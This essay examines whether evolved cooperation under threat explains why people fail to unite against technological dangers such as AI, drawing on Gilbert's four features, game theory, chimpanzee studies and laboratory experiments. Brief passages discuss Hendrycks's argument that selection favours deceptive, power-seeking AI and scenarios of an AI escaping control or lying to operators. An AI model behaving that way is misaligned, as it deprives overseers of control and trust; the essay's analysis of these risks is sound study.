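# Why technological threats may fail to unite people: evolved cooperation under threat and its limits

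## The argument and the claims it rests on

Threat-dependent cooperation is the tendency to help one's group more when it is in danger than when it is safe. Sociologists, political scientists, economists and biologists have all written about it, usually under other names. One explanation is that natural selection favoured ancestors who cooperated under attack, and their descendants inherited the tendency. A pessimistic argument about modern technology starts from this explanation. If the tendency evolved in small bands whose worst dangers were often other people, it may need something like an enemy to trigger it. A danger with no identifiable enemy and no known date might then leave people unmoved, however large it is.

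The argument is meant to explain why people rally after an attack, yet many who say that a technology could end in catastrophe do little together to prevent one. People first gave this kind of explanation in debates about climate change, and now also give it in discussions of artificial intelligence (AI).

### Gilbert's four features

Daniel Gilbert, a psychologist at Harvard University, made the argument in *If only gay sex caused global warming* (2006), a Los Angeles Times article. He wrote that the United States government would spend billions of dollars that year fighting terrorism and essentially nothing fighting global warming, although he thought the flooding of lower Manhattan was more likely than another shoe bomb on an aeroplane. He attributed the difference to four features that terrorism has and global warming lacks. In a 2014 talk in Athens, *It's the end of the world as we know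 it*, he labelled them intentional, immoral, imminent and instantaneous.

An intentional danger is one that someone causes on purpose. Gilbert's example is anthrax, which worried people more than influenza even though it killed almost no one in a year and influenza killed between 250,000 and 500,000. An immoral danger offends people's moral sense. He wrote that every society has moral rules about food and sex but none has a moral rule about atmospheric chemistry, so people get angry about flag burning and not about carbon dioxide. An imminent danger is close in time. People duck a baseball within milliseconds, but he says the brain's ability to avoid a danger still out of sight evolved late and is unreliable. An instantaneous danger arrives all at once. Gilbert told his Athens audience that people are furious when an oil company spills a thousand barrels in a day but don't mind when it spills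 one barrel a day for a thousand days.

The labels vary between accounts. Zuckerman, a blogger who wrote up a talk Gilbert gave in 2007, recorded them as personal, abrupt, immoral and now, which spells PAIN. "Personal" is looser than "intentional" because it can mean that a danger comes from a person or that it affects oneself. A flood in one's own street is personal only in the second sense.

Gilbert's list is an informed conjecture with vivid illustrations, not a finding from an experiment. On his blog, in *Magic by Numbers* (2006), he recalled that somebody had asked him why people who quit smoking and save for retirement stay calm about global warming, and that the answers came quickly. The newspaper article cites no study in which researchers varied the four features and measured what people then did. Others could test the conjecture on climate change, the danger he chose.

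Gilbert's article quickly reached people who worry about human extinction. On 5 July 2006, three days after publication, James Hughes of Trinity College forwarded it to a mailing list on existential risks (dangers that could end humanity or cripple its future). Tyler Emerson forwarded it the same day to SL4, a list whose members discussed advanced AI and its consequences. Neither man added a comment, so the messages show that the idea interested them but not what they thought of it.

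Newspaper readers disputed the argument at once. In *We are the villain*, a letter to the Los Angeles Times, Tannenhaus (2006) objected that Europeans drove less and bought more efficient cars, which would be unlikely if the human brain could not respond to the problem. The objection has some force, because a trait that all humans share cannot by itself explain why countries differ. But Tannenhaus also mentioned that petrol cost more than twice as much in Europe as in the United States, and people who drive less because fuel is expensive are responding to its price, not to a threat. Another reader accepted that a danger needs a villain and said that the public was the villain in global warming.

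Gilbert has since allowed for more exceptions than the article did. In the Athens talk he said that people can respond to threats without the four features, but only with effort, the way they learn algebra. In an interview for NPR's *Why climate change threats don't trigger an immediate response from human brains* (2019), the presenter pointed out that farmers with ruined crops already face climate change as a present danger. Gilbert replied that these are the people who are up in arms, as his theory predicts. In the same interview he credited the activist Greta Thunberg with turning global warming into a wrong that adults do to children. Both remarks fit the theory but weaken its gloomy conclusion. If a sixteen-year-old's speech can add the moral offence that a danger lacked, then the features depend partly on how people describe the danger, and describing it differently might be enough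 to rouse people.

### External danger as a source of hope

The same evolutionary premise can support the opposite expectation. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that companies and armed forces under competitive pressure will adopt whichever AI systems serve them best, and that the systems that spread will tend to be deceptive, power-seeking and indifferent to people. Most of the paper is about selection among machines, but the conclusion discusses how selection affects animals and people. Hendrycks writes there that, in biology, external dangers can give individuals a reason to set aside their differences and cooperate. He therefore urges the companies and nations developing AI to recognise that it could be catastrophic and to cooperate on an unprecedented scale.

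Hendrycks makes that remark in a single sentence and cites no evidence for it there. It also depends on the developers first recognising the danger, and Gilbert would say that this condition is the problem. Both men think danger can bring people together, but they disagree, in effect, about whether a danger like AI is the kind that does.

*The Old Savage in the New Civilization V. 2*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, is pessimistic for a different reason. It argues that the average citizen understands very little of how AI systems work or what is at stake, while the technology keeps accelerating. On this view, the obstacle is ignorance rather than missing cues. People who have never heard of a danger will not act against it, whatever its features, but informing them could change that. Gilbert's claim is stronger because it is about people who have the information and remain unmoved.

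### Four claims

Behind Gilbert's argument lies the concept of evolutionary mismatch: a trait served ancestors well in their environment and serves their descendants badly in a changed one. In the Athens talk Gilbert described the brain as a machine that evolved for small numbers of hunter-gatherers on the African plains 200,000 years ago. Psychologists have begun to bring the concept to AI as well, as the title of *Artificial intelligence, fundamental motives, and evolutionary mismatch* (2025) indicates. Applied to cooperation against technological danger, the argument comes to four claims:

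1. Natural selection favoured threat-dependent cooperation in human ancestors.
2. Particular trigger cues set the response off: an agent behind the danger, moral offence, nearness in time and suddenness.
3. Technological dangers such as AI lack those cues.
4. Technological dangers therefore do not unite people.

Each claim needs its own evidence. Evolutionary models, studies of other animals and the record of early human conflict could support the claim about selection. Even if that claim is true, any serious danger might trigger the response, in which case the claim about cues is false. Conversely, people might react strongly to enemies and weakly to slow hazards because they were raised to, without any specific adaptation.

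The argument also rests on an unstated assumption that people cooperate only when they face an enemy, an outrage or a sudden blow. Even if such cues are enough to make people cooperate, they may not be necessary. The conclusion fails if people can also be brought to act together by a law, a treaty, a tax or the deliberate effort that Gilbert himself allows. Evidence that terrorism alarms people more than global warming shows at best that the cues help.

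Another difficulty is that a threat may unite people only within their own group. Some evolutionary accounts tie human generosity to conflict between groups. They describe parochial altruism, which combines costly help for members of one's own group with hostility to outsiders. If threat-dependent cooperation is parochial, an enemy will unite the people on each side while driving the sides further apart. That would matter a great deal for a danger that crosses borders. A government that presents AI chiefly as a weapon in a rival's hands might get its citizens to cooperate with one another but make an agreement with the rival harder to reach. So a technological danger could fully trigger the evolved response and still not produce the cooperation that Hendrycks asks for.

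### Noticing, fearing and cooperating

Noticing a danger, fearing it, and cooperating against it don't always occur together, though writers on this subject often fail to distinguish them. Noticing a danger means attending to it and accepting that it is real. Cooperating against it means making some sacrifice for a benefit that others share.

People can accept that a danger exists without fearing it much, as a poll on climate change illustrates. TIME's *The Battle Over Global Warming Is All in Your Head* reported an older Pew Research Center survey in which 69 per cent of Americans accepted that the earth was warming, but only one in four saw the warming as a major threat. The survey does not show what the frightened quarter did, and fear need not lead to cooperation. Frightened people may hoard, flee, or vote for a leader who promises to handle the matter alone.

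Most of Gilbert's examples are not about cooperation. His anthrax example is about attention and worry. A person who ducks a baseball needs nobody's help. His example of a refrigerator whose hum rises in pitch unnoticed over several weeks is about perception. He does imagine the citizens of Los Angeles shutting down the city if a few decades of traffic growth had arrived in one day, but this is a thought experiment. His main evidence of joint action is US spending against terrorism, but the government raised that money through taxes, which people must pay whether or not they are afraid. The spending may show that fear moves voters or officials, which is important, but it does not show that individuals became more willing to make sacrifices for one another.

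The distinction matters because evidence about whether people fear a danger doesn't show whether they cooperate against it. If most people said in a survey that they fear AI, that would be evidence against the claim that people don't fear AI, but not against the claim about cooperation. A treaty between governments would be evidence against the claim that technological dangers never produce cooperation, even if most citizens had never thought about the danger.

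### How AI fares on Gilbert's list

The claim that technological dangers lack the cues is less obviously true of AI than of global warming. Unlike carbon dioxide, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) pursue goals, and people can see companies and governments behind them. Which cues are present also depends on which AI danger a person has in mind. Hendrycks contrasts the fear that one fanatical system will destroy humanity with his own view, in which evolutionary pressures erode human control while people hand over more and more decisions to machines.

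| Feature | Global warming, as Gilbert scores it | An AI system that suddenly escapes control | AI systems that displace people by degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional | No | Yes, if people regard the system as an agent | Partly: the firms and governments that deploy it act on purpose, though none may intend the outcome |
| Immoral | No | Likely, if the system deceives or its makers were reckless | Possible, where people can name a culprit |
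| Imminent | No | Depends on whose forecast a person believes | Partly: delegation has begun, but the worst harm lies ahead |
| Instantaneous | No | Yes | No |

Even the entry for intention is open to dispute, because Gilbert's Athens talk has evidence for both answers. He said that players in economic games get very angry at an unfair offer from another person but don't mind the same offer from a computer, and that people report more pain from an electric shock when a person delivers it than when a machine does. That evidence suggests people would not see a machine as an enemy, however purposefully it behaved. But he also said that the brain's network for understanding other minds never switches off, so people see faces in clouds and a running man in a few moving dots. If people find agency in dots, they can surely find it in a system that converses with them. Which tendency is stronger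 has to be tested, and the result may differ between a system that makes a mean offer in a laboratory and one that lies to its operators.

The moral entries depend on blame. A company that released a dangerous product to beat a competitor is a familiar kind of wrongdoer, much closer to Gilbert's villain than a warming ocean is. But anger at a company may take the form of a lawsuit or a boycott and have little to do with the risk of catastrophe. Some writers also hold that people already fear AI too much, which would be odd if AI had none of the features that arouse alarm. The claim that AI lacks the trigger cues is therefore unsettled. It looks strongest for the slow loss of control that Hendrycks describes and weakest for a visible attack by an AI system at a known time.

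### The rival explanation: incentives

Cooperation can also fail because of free riding, which means taking a shared benefit while leaving others to provide it. This problem has nothing to do with evolved alarms. Economists study it with the public goods game, an experiment in which players choose how much money to keep and how much to put into a shared fund. Suppose four players have 10 coins each, and the experimenter doubles whatever is in the fund and divides it equally among them. If all four contribute everything, each ends with 20 coins. If nobody contributes, each keeps 10. But a player gets back only half a coin for each coin he contributes, so each does better by holding back. If one player keeps his 10 coins while the other three give all of theirs, he ends with 25 and they end with 15 each.

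Hendrycks discusses this explanation at length in the paper that ends on the hopeful remark. Every fisher may know that the stock is about to collapse and still gain by fishing on, because one boat's restraint would change little. He also imagines commanders who estimate a 10 per cent chance of losing control if they give AI weapons more autonomy. They are certain to lose the war if they refrain while the enemy does not. If the remaining 90 per cent is a good result for them, they should refrain only if they regard a loss of control as more than ten times as bad as defeat. Both sides may therefore give the weapons more autonomy even though they dread them. On this view, people fail to unite against a technological danger because each would bear the burden of restraint while everyone shared the safety, and feeling the threat more vividly makes little difference.

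The evolutionary argument might seem to have an advantage here, since it explains why an enemy unites people when a natural hazard does not. But incentives can explain that too. The general phenomenon is the common-enemy effect, the rise in cooperation among people who face the same enemy or hazard. A popular illustration comes from SPSP's *My Enemy's Enemy Is My Friend*, an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. It recounts how Ronald Reagan asked Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985 whether the Soviet Union would help the United States against an attack by aliens, and Gorbachev agreed that it would. De Jaegher (2021), in *Common-Enemy Effects*, reviews the research on the subject and counts nature as well as individuals and groups among possible enemies. He sorts the game-theoretic work, which analyses choices whose results depend on what others choose, into four strands:

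- A threat can make each player's own effort more critical to the result.
- Experiments find a behavioural effect that arises from interaction between groups.
- Players in a contest may form a coalition against another player.
- The enemy of an enemy may become a friend, through social ties, altruistic preferences or a reputation for helping.

*Cooperation and the common enemy effect* (De Jaegher and Hoyer, 2012) clearly demonstrates the claim that effort becomes more critical. Two players share a resource worth V to each of them, and each decides whether to defend their own position at a cost C. One attack then comes. If it hits a defended position, the resource survives; if it hits an undefended one, both players lose everything. V lies between C and 2C, so full protection is worth more to each player than C, but the half that one player's defence provides is worth less. The figures in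 brackets use V = 3 and C = 2.

| What the two players do | Against nature, which strikes at random | Against an attacker who sees who is undefended |
|---|---|---|
| Both defend | V − C each (1) | V − C each (1) |
| Only one defends | Defender V/2 − C (−0.5); free rider V/2 (1.5) | Defender −C (−2); free rider 0 |
| Neither defends | 0 each | 0 each |

Against nature, a player whose partner defends gets 1 by defending and 1.5 by free riding. If the partner does not defend, he gets −0.5 by defending and 0 by not defending. Not defending is better either way, so neither player defends and both get 0, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. The problem is worse in larger groups. With n players, not defending is the better choice whenever V is less than n times C, because any one undefended player is less likely to be hit. An intelligent attacker, however, always strikes the undefended position.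 A player whose partner defends now gets 1 by defending and 0 by not defending, so joint defence becomes stable and the game becomes a stag hunt. Mutual non-defence is also stable, and it is safer for a player who doubts his partner, so an intelligent enemy makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

In this model, an enemy can unite the players where a natural hazard cannot, even though they feel no anger or fear and have no evolutionary history. The result is fragile. *Collective action and the common enemy effect* (De Jaegher and Hoyer, 2016) shows that the attacker's intelligence matters only if defenders act first and visibly and the attacker cannot commit to striking at random. *By-product mutualism with evolving common enemies* (De Jaegher, 2017) studies cooperation in which each party serves its own interest and helps others incidentally, and shows that a harsher threat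 can also discourage such cooperation. Still, the model makes it harder to confirm Gilbert's list from history. If a country mobilises against an invader and neglects its flood defences, its citizens may be reacting to the invader with an evolved sense of alarm, or they may have correctly judged that an invader, unlike a flood, will look for weak points.

To tell the explanations apart, a researcher has to vary one thing at a time. If people cooperate more when they hear of an enemy than when they hear of a storm, even though their incentives are the same, the cues explain some of the cooperation. Incentives matter if cooperation rises when free riding stops being beneficial and the threat is still described the same way. Both may operate at once, since fear could move voters to support a treaty whose inspections and penalties then remove the reward for cheating. Hendrycks points to treaties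 on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as proof that rival nations can limit a shared risk. Incentives readily explain such agreements, but the nations also faced enemies who could use these weapons, so the treaties alone can't separate the effect of incentives from that of the cues.

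## Chimpanzees that hear strangers, and how cooperation under threat could evolve

If natural selection favoured threat-dependent cooperation in human ancestors, related species might show a similar tendency today. Chimpanzees are an obvious species to test because they and bonobos are the closest living relatives of humans, and neighbouring chimpanzee groups are nearly always hostile to one another. In *Uniting against a common enemy*, Brooks, Onishi and colleagues (2021) played the calls of strangers to captive chimpanzees and watched how they then treated members of their own group.

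### The playback experiment

The experiment involved 29 adults in five groups at the Kumamoto Sanctuary in Japan. Three groups had five males each, and the other two each had one male, with four females in one group and eight in the other. On each experimental day, a group heard crow calls in one session and pant-hoots from unfamiliar males in the other. Pant-hoots are loud calls that chimpanzees use over long distances. About half an hour after the first call, keepers gave the group two bundles of cardboard tubes filled with food. A single animal could hold a whole bundle, so the chimpanzees had something to compete for. Four groups completed four experimental days, and one completed three.

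Every two minutes, observers noted what each animal was doing and how far apart each pair was. They also recorded all play and aggression. Brooks and colleagues tested two hypotheses. If outside threats bring a group together, the animals should be tense but stay closer and fight less. If threats only cause stress, the tension should lead to more fighting within the group, especially over food.

| Behaviour after strangers' calls, compared with crow calls | While the calls played | After the food arrived |
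|---|---|---|
| Distance between animals | Closer together | No difference |
| Scratching and grooming oneself, a sign of stress | More | No difference |
| Grooming others | More at first, then the difference faded | No difference |
| Resting | Less at first, then the difference faded | More at first, then the difference faded |
| Play | Less | More |
| Aggression | No difference | Less |

The clearest sign of cohesion came during feeding. After strangers' calls, the odds that an animal behaved aggressively were about a quarter of the odds after crow calls (95 per cent confidence interval for the odds ratio, 0.09 to 0.70), and the odds of play were about three times as high. But the animals played less while the strangers' calls were sounding, which was not expected under the cohesion hypothesis. Brooks and colleagues suggest that they were too vigilant or stressed to play, which is plausible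 but is an explanation after the fact.

The experiment has other weaknesses. These chimpanzees had never met a real rival group as adults, although about half had begun life in the wild. The five groups differed considerably in their reactions. Brooks and colleagues did not play the calls of familiar chimpanzees as a second control, so any pant-hoots, not only those of strangers, might have had the same effect. They think this unlikely, because an earlier study of captive chimpanzees linked the calls of familiar neighbours to more aggression, not less.

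The choice of crows matters more for Gilbert's argument. Crow calls are harmless, so the experiment compares a threat with no threat. It did not include the sound of a leopard or a storm, so it cannot show that rivals unite chimpanzees more than other dangers do. It also measured tolerance, such as sitting closer to companions and leaving their food alone, rather than sacrifice to protect them.

Brooks, van Heijst and colleagues (2024), in *Increased alertness and moderate ingroup cohesion in bonobos' response to outgroup cues*, repeated the playback without the contest over food in eight groups of bonobos, a species that observers have never reported killing members of other groups. The bonobos groomed one another more after hearing strangers' calls but did not move closer together, and the overall effect was weaker than in chimpanzees. A response that humans, chimpanzees and bonobos share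 may come from a common ancestor that lived five or six million years ago. The evidence for this is preliminary because it depends mainly on grooming in 40 captive animals, and the observers knew which calls were playing.

### Rival groups in the wild

*Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* (Lemoine, Samuni and colleagues, 2022) reviews decades of fieldwork, which makes up for some of what a sanctuary lacks. Chimpanzees patrol the borders of their territory together, moving quietly and staying closer to each other than usual. In the Taï forest of Ivory Coast, they travel in larger parties when conflict with neighbours is intense, and males who take part in patrols and encounters are less aggressive towards their own group.

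Conflict between groups affects chimpanzees' survival and reproduction enough for natural selection to act. Across nine communities, attacks by other groups killed between 69 and 287 chimpanzees per 100,000 each year, similar to the rate of killings between groups of human hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers. At Taï, females in larger territories give birth at shorter intervals, and infants are less likely to survive if their group was under heavy pressure from neighbours during the pregnancy. But a territory benefits every member, including those who stay behind when the others patrol, so chimpanzees face the free-rider problem too. They are more likely to join an encounter with another group when relatives or close social partners take part.

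Chimpanzees also judge the odds before approaching a stranger. When researchers played the call of a single strange male, wild chimpanzees approached the loudspeaker only if their party contained at least three adult males. Even in a species with lethal conflict between groups, an enemy's call does not always lead to joint action.

Results from other animals vary. Dwarf mongooses, green woodhoopoes and some cichlid fish draw together after signs of a rival group. Vervet monkeys that take part in a clash receive more grooming afterwards. But Brooks and colleagues also cite studies in which capuchins, lion-tailed macaques and bonnet macaques became more aggressive towards members of their own group. The chimpanzee results are therefore evidence about the human lineage, but they don't establish a rule for all social primates.

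### Why helping a threatened group can pay the helper

Barclay and Benard (2020), in *The effects of social vs. asocial threats on group cooperation*, explain that even selfish individuals may cooperate under threat, because anyone who depends on a group has a stake in its survival.

Suppose living in the group is worth 100 units of food to a member, and he gets nothing if the group is destroyed. The chance of destruction is 20 per cent. He can reduce it to 10 per cent by standing guard, which uses up 5 units.

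- **Serious danger:** If he does nothing, he can expect 80 units. If he stands guard, he can expect 90 minus 5, which is 85, so guarding pays.
- **Slight danger:** If the chance of destruction is only 2 per cent, he can expect 98 units by doing nothing. Even if guarding removed the whole risk, he would end with 95.
- **Hopeless danger:** If the group is certain to perish whatever he does, guarding wastes 5 units.

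The member helps when the danger is serious and his help makes a difference, so threat can produce cooperation without any altruism. Whether he helps also depends on how much he stands to lose and on what the others do. If he could join another group and get 60 units there after his own was destroyed, he could expect 92 units by doing nothing and 91 by standing guard, so he would not help. If the others' guarding has already cut the risk to 3 per cent, his own can gain him at most 3 units, less than the 5 he gives up by guarding. Everyone would like somebody else to do the work, a situation game theorists call a volunteer's dilemma.

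The calculation gives the same result whether the threat is an enemy or an equally probable flood. Barclay and Benard nevertheless expect people to have evolved to respond more strongly to social threats, which come from other groups, than to asocial threats such as disease or drought, for three reasons. First, rivals are less closely related to a person than groupmates are, so evolution can favour helping groupmates against them. Second, victory over rivals can bring land, resources or mates, while surviving a drought only prevents a loss. Third, a strong defence may deter rivals in future, but it cannot deter a drought. Barclay and Benard tested their prediction in an experiment on people.

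### Models of war and hardship

Having a stake in a group does not explain why someone would help it when he loses more than he can hope to get back. *The coevolution of parochial altruism and war* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) models how such sacrifice might spread. *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* (Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues, 2025) describes the model as combining two traits. Altruists benefit their group at a personal loss, and non-altruists do not. Parochial individuals avoid peaceful dealings with outsiders and provoke conflict, while tolerant ones do neither. Over long periods, the modelled population moves between peaceful times, when tolerant non-altruists are the most common, and warlike times, when parochial altruists become more common.

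Altruists do worse than the selfish members of their own group, so it is hard to see how they can spread. *Games and enculturation* traces the general answer to a proof by Price that selection between groups can outweigh an individual's incentive to shirk. In a simplified example, not taken from Choi and Bowles, there are two groups of ten, one with eight altruists and the other with two. Altruists leave 1.8 offspring each and everyone else leaves 2. In peacetime, the altruists' share of the whole population falls from 50 per cent to about 47. If the groups fight, the group with more altruists wins and the other dies out. The altruists' share within the winning group still falls, from 80 to 78 per cent, but because only that group is left, their share of the whole population rises from 50 to 78 per cent.

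In Choi and Bowles's model, war makes altruism worth having, and altruism spreads together with hostility to outsiders. Of the models discussed here, this one most strongly supports the claim that people need an enemy, but it gives no reason to think that suddenness or moral offence matters.

A computer simulation suggests the opposite. *Environmental adversity and uncertainty favour cooperation* (Andras, Lazarus and Roberts, 2007) models a population of about 1,500 individuals that must spend resources to survive. Each one repeatedly meets a neighbour and either cooperates or competes. The payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma, so competing always seems better for the individual. The amount each one receives then varies randomly, and the researchers set how widely. Offspring inherit their parent's inclination to cooperate, with small random changes.

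Andras and colleagues simulated 20 populations, with no rival groups, at each of three levels of uncertainty about resources. The surviving populations settled at higher levels of cooperation when resources were more uncertain. The researchers compare cooperation to insurance, because partners who share gains and losses are less exposed to a run of bad luck. They also argue mathematically that a harsh environment makes resources more uncertain for the individual, so adversity should also increase cooperation.

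The simulation shows that cooperation can rise without an enemy, but Andras and colleagues acknowledge that they have no analytical proof of why it did. Offspring start life near their parent, so some of the cooperation was between relatives, which is easier to explain than cooperation between unrelated individuals.

In *Collective action and the collaborative brain*, Gavrilets (2015) directly compared enemies with natural hazards. In his "us versus nature" game, a group's success depends on its members' effort, as in hunting large animals or fending off predators. In his "us versus them" game, groups compete for resources, and each group's share depends on its effort relative to the others'. In both games, effort reduces the number of offspring an individual has, group members share the reward equally, and successful groups replace those that fail.

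Against nature, members evolve to make an effort only if the following quantity is greater than 1:

R = (b / cX₀) × n^(α − 1)

Here b is the benefit to each member, c is the cost of a unit of effort, n is the size of the group, and X₀ is the group effort that gives an even chance of success. Gavrilets calls α collaborative ability. When α is 1, the members' efforts add up, and when it is higher, they achieve more together than the sum of their efforts. In a group of eight with b = 1, c = 1, X₀ = 4 and α = 1, R is one quarter, so nobody makes any effort. Collaborative ability would have to rise above about 1.67 before anyone did.

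When groups compete with each other, every member evolves to make an effort of (1 + b)/nc, which is 0.25 for the same values of b, c, n and α. The two games differ because a contest rewards relative effort. A small effort wins a large share if the other groups are nearly idle, but it achieves almost nothing against a drought.

Gavrilets concludes that collaboration probably arose first in conflict between groups, which then favoured a greater ability to collaborate. Once people had that ability, they benefited from using it against natural hazards as well, so on this account they no longer need an enemy in order to collaborate. *Evolutionary foundations of social identity* instead proposes that early humans began to collaborate about two million years ago to hunt or scavenge large game, possibly because a change in climate had brought more competition for other food. If so, the original stimulus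 may have been a slow environmental change, the kind of danger that Gilbert thinks people are worst at noticing.

In both the simulation and Gavrilets's model, individuals inherit a fixed tendency to cooperate in a given kind of situation; they don't notice a danger and then decide to help more. The results may therefore explain why dangerous conditions produced cooperative people, but they don't address Gilbert's argument, which is about an alarm that some dangers set off and others do not. Barclay and Benard's reasoning about stakes comes closer to describing a response to danger, and it applies to natural hazards as well as enemies.

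### Alliances against a larger enemy

Parochial altruism would be a poor basis for cooperation against a danger that crosses borders, but people have often changed whom they count as an ally. *The Evolutionary-Ecological Basis of Xenophilia* (Grueter, 2026) lists defence against a shared enemy among the causes of friendly relations between groups, along with trade, marriage and the exchange of information. On Choiseul in the Solomon Islands, several groups would ally to fight a similar alliance. The Iroquois Confederacy allowed its member nations to coordinate military strategy, particularly against European encroachment. Grueter also cites Switzerland as a country that foreign threats helped to unite.

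These cases show that hostility toward a particular group is not fixed. But the alliances were limited. The Iroquois nations kept their autonomy, as did allied villages among the Yanomamö of the Amazon, and some Yanomamö alliances served to lure a third group to a feast and kill its members. Each alliance extended cooperation to more people but still left some outside, so these examples do not show that a danger without an outside enemy could unite everyone.

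Evidence on natural hazards is mixed. After Cyclone Pam struck Vanuatu in 2015, people who had seen more of others' distress gave more money to both their own group and outsiders in an economic game. But a study of 98 societies found that food shortages and disasters encouraged sharing within communities and not beyond them. Grueter cites other research in which unpredictable conditions made groups more territorial or aggressive. A shared hazard can bring neighbours together, but it can also turn them against each other if it leaves them competing for what remains.

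### Disputes over ancestral war and group selection

Models that depend on war work only if war was common and deadly among human ancestors. In the example of the two groups, altruists become rarer in every peaceful generation, so wars must be frequent enough to offset this decline. According to *Do we harm others even if we don't need to?*, ethnographic research suggests that warfare was a leading cause of death in foraging societies. Gavrilets notes that others dispute this, citing Culotta's *Science* article *Latest skirmish over ancestral violence strikes blow for peace* (2013). Chimpanzee killings do not settle the matter, because bonobos are just as closely related to humans and nobody has seen them kill their neighbours.

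Researchers also dispute whether selection between groups was strong enough to spread genes for sacrifice. Böhm and colleagues report that critics attacked the extra assumptions Choi and Bowles used to fit their model to genetic evolution, and that most scholars now find the genetic version implausible. Gavrilets's model also depends partly on some groups replacing others, so doubts about group selection affect it too, though the criticisms of Choi and Bowles's assumptions may not apply. The argument from a member's stake in his group is less vulnerable to these doubts, since the helper gains from helping. *Cooperation and conflict* points out that even wartime cooperation need not be altruism in the strict sense, because it may not reduce the helper's lifetime reproduction.

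### If people learn the response

Choi and Bowles's model can also describe how customs spread. *Inter-Group Conflict and Cooperation* presents this version, in which groups whose customs help them in conflict spread those customs by conquering and absorbing other groups. Böhm and colleagues also consider a faster process, in which war changes people's preferences within a lifetime or a few generations.

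They looked for such changes among the Nyangatom, a small society in Ethiopia that fights with neighbouring peoples. Of 61 participants from a dangerous border area, 54 per cent had recently taken part in violent conflict, compared with 16 per cent of 50 participants from the interior. The border people were more generous to other Nyangatom, as the model predicts. But they were no more biased against a hostile neighbouring people than those in the interior, almost all of whom were also biased. Böhm and colleagues also studied 236 Americans, who favoured their own side more strongly when they perceived more conflict with the other side, but were not more generous to their own side overall. Generosity and bias therefore seem to respond to different things, which is hard to reconcile with a theory in which they rise together. Neither study shows whether the response is evolved or learned, because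 natural selection could have produced people who adjust to their circumstances.

The captive chimpanzees reacted to strangers without any adult experience of rival groups, which gives some support to the idea that the response is inherited. This does not show that humans inherited the same response, or that an enemy is its only trigger. Barclay and Benard expect evolved heuristics to guide people, but their explanation would also hold if people worked out for themselves, or learned from their elders, that they will suffer if their group fails.

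If the response is entirely learned, natural selection did not favour it directly, and the argument's first claim is false. The other claims could still be true, but the pessimistic conclusion would be weaker, because education and experience could change which dangers people respond to, perhaps within a generation. Societies with different histories should also be alarmed by different dangers.

If people decide whether to cooperate by reasoning, the cues matter mainly as evidence of how large the danger is and whether helping would reduce it. People who do nothing about a technological danger might then be free riding, or they might doubt the forecasts. Better evidence could remove that doubt even if nobody saw the danger as an enemy.

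## Two experiments on how a threat is described

Laboratory experiments can separate the effect of a trigger cue from that of incentives. Researchers keep the payoffs the same and change only the words describing the danger, so any difference in behaviour must come from the words.

### A rival firm or a poor economy

Barclay and Benard used this method to test their prediction that people cooperate more against social threats than against asocial ones. They recruited 120 people at the University of Guelph in Canada, divided them into 40 groups of three, and had each group play 20 rounds of a public goods game. Players read that they were co-owners of a firm that might go bankrupt. Half of the groups read that an uncertain economy might leave the firm without enough money to keep operating, and the other half read that rival firms might outcompete it. Fewer than 6 per cent of the words differed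 between the two versions.

A round went as follows:

1. The computer drew a risk of bankruptcy at random, between 0 and 100 per cent, and kept it secret.
2. One player, the "sales leader", received 80 lab dollars (L$). The other two received L$50 each.
3. Each player could spend up to L$10 on changing the risk that the computer was about to announce. Every L$1 moved the announced figure up or down by 5 percentage points and left the true risk as it was.
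4. The computer announced the risk, and each player decided how much to put into a shared fund.
5. The computer multiplied the fund by 1.5 and divided it equally among the three. Every L$1 in the fund also cut the true risk by half a percentage point.
6. If the firm failed, all three players lost their earnings from that round and the one before. If it survived, they kept their earnings, and the sales leader lost the position if he had kept less money than the other two combined.

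Suppose the true risk is 40 per cent and one player spends L$4 on exaggerating it. The computer then announces 60 per cent. If the three players contribute L$20 between them, the firm's actual chance of failing is 30 per cent.

A selfish player gives nothing in an ordinary public goods game, but here he may have a reason to give. Suppose he will have L$100 from this round and the last one if the firm survives, and the risk that it fails is 40 per cent. His expected earnings are 0.6 × 100, or L$60. If he puts another L$1 into the fund, he gets half of it back, which leaves him L$99.50 if the firm survives, and the chance of survival rises to 60.5 per cent. His expected earnings are then 0.605 × 99.50, or about L$60.20, a gain of about L$0.20. At a risk of 80 per cent, the gain would be about L$0.40. If the other players have already removed the risk, giving L$1 costs him L$0.50. Giving also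 leaves him less money for winning or defending the position of sales leader. These incentives are the same whether the instructions mention rivals or the economy.

Players responded to the risk much as these incentives would suggest, contributing another 0.24 per cent of their money for each additional percentage point of perceived risk. A player facing a 75 per cent risk therefore gave about 12 percentage points more than one facing a 25 per cent risk. Players who had read about rival firms contributed 7.36 percentage points more than those who had read about the economy (p = 0.029, meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about three times in a hundred). Sales leaders and their partners reacted alike. Contributions declined over the 20 rounds in both versions, but the gap between the versions didn't shrink significantly.

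The size of the effect is uncertain. The experiment had only 20 groups for each description, and a p-value of 0.029 implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1 to 14 points. The firms facing rivals failed in 15 per cent of rounds and the others in 19 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The description also seemed to matter less as the danger grew. At low risks, players gave more when the threat was a rival, but at high risks they gave about the same in both versions. The gap narrowed by about 8 points as the risk rose from 10 to 90 per cent. Barclay and Benard explain this with the phrase "dead is dead", meaning that members of a group that is almost sure to fail have reason enough to cooperate, whatever the source of the danger. The narrowing is only suggestive, since it just misses the usual standard of significance (p = 0.057) and comes from a supplementary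 analysis.

If the effect is real, a danger with no enemy behind it prompts less cooperation, though the difference may vanish once people think the danger is nearly certain. That is a milder conclusion than Gilbert's. The effect would still matter for a technological catastrophe that people consider unlikely, because the description made the most difference in a range that includes chances of 5 or 10 per cent. The players saw a figure for the risk on their screens, but people outside the laboratory have to estimate it themselves, and a danger with no enemy may also seem less probable to them.

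The experiment tests only one of Gilbert's four features, an agent behind the danger. Neither description involved any wrongdoing, and bankruptcy was equally near and sudden in both. Barclay and Benard expect real enemies to have a larger effect than a few words about imaginary firms. The experiment can't show whether the players inherited their response, since people also learn from sport, school and work to try harder when they have a competitor.

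### Competition without a rival

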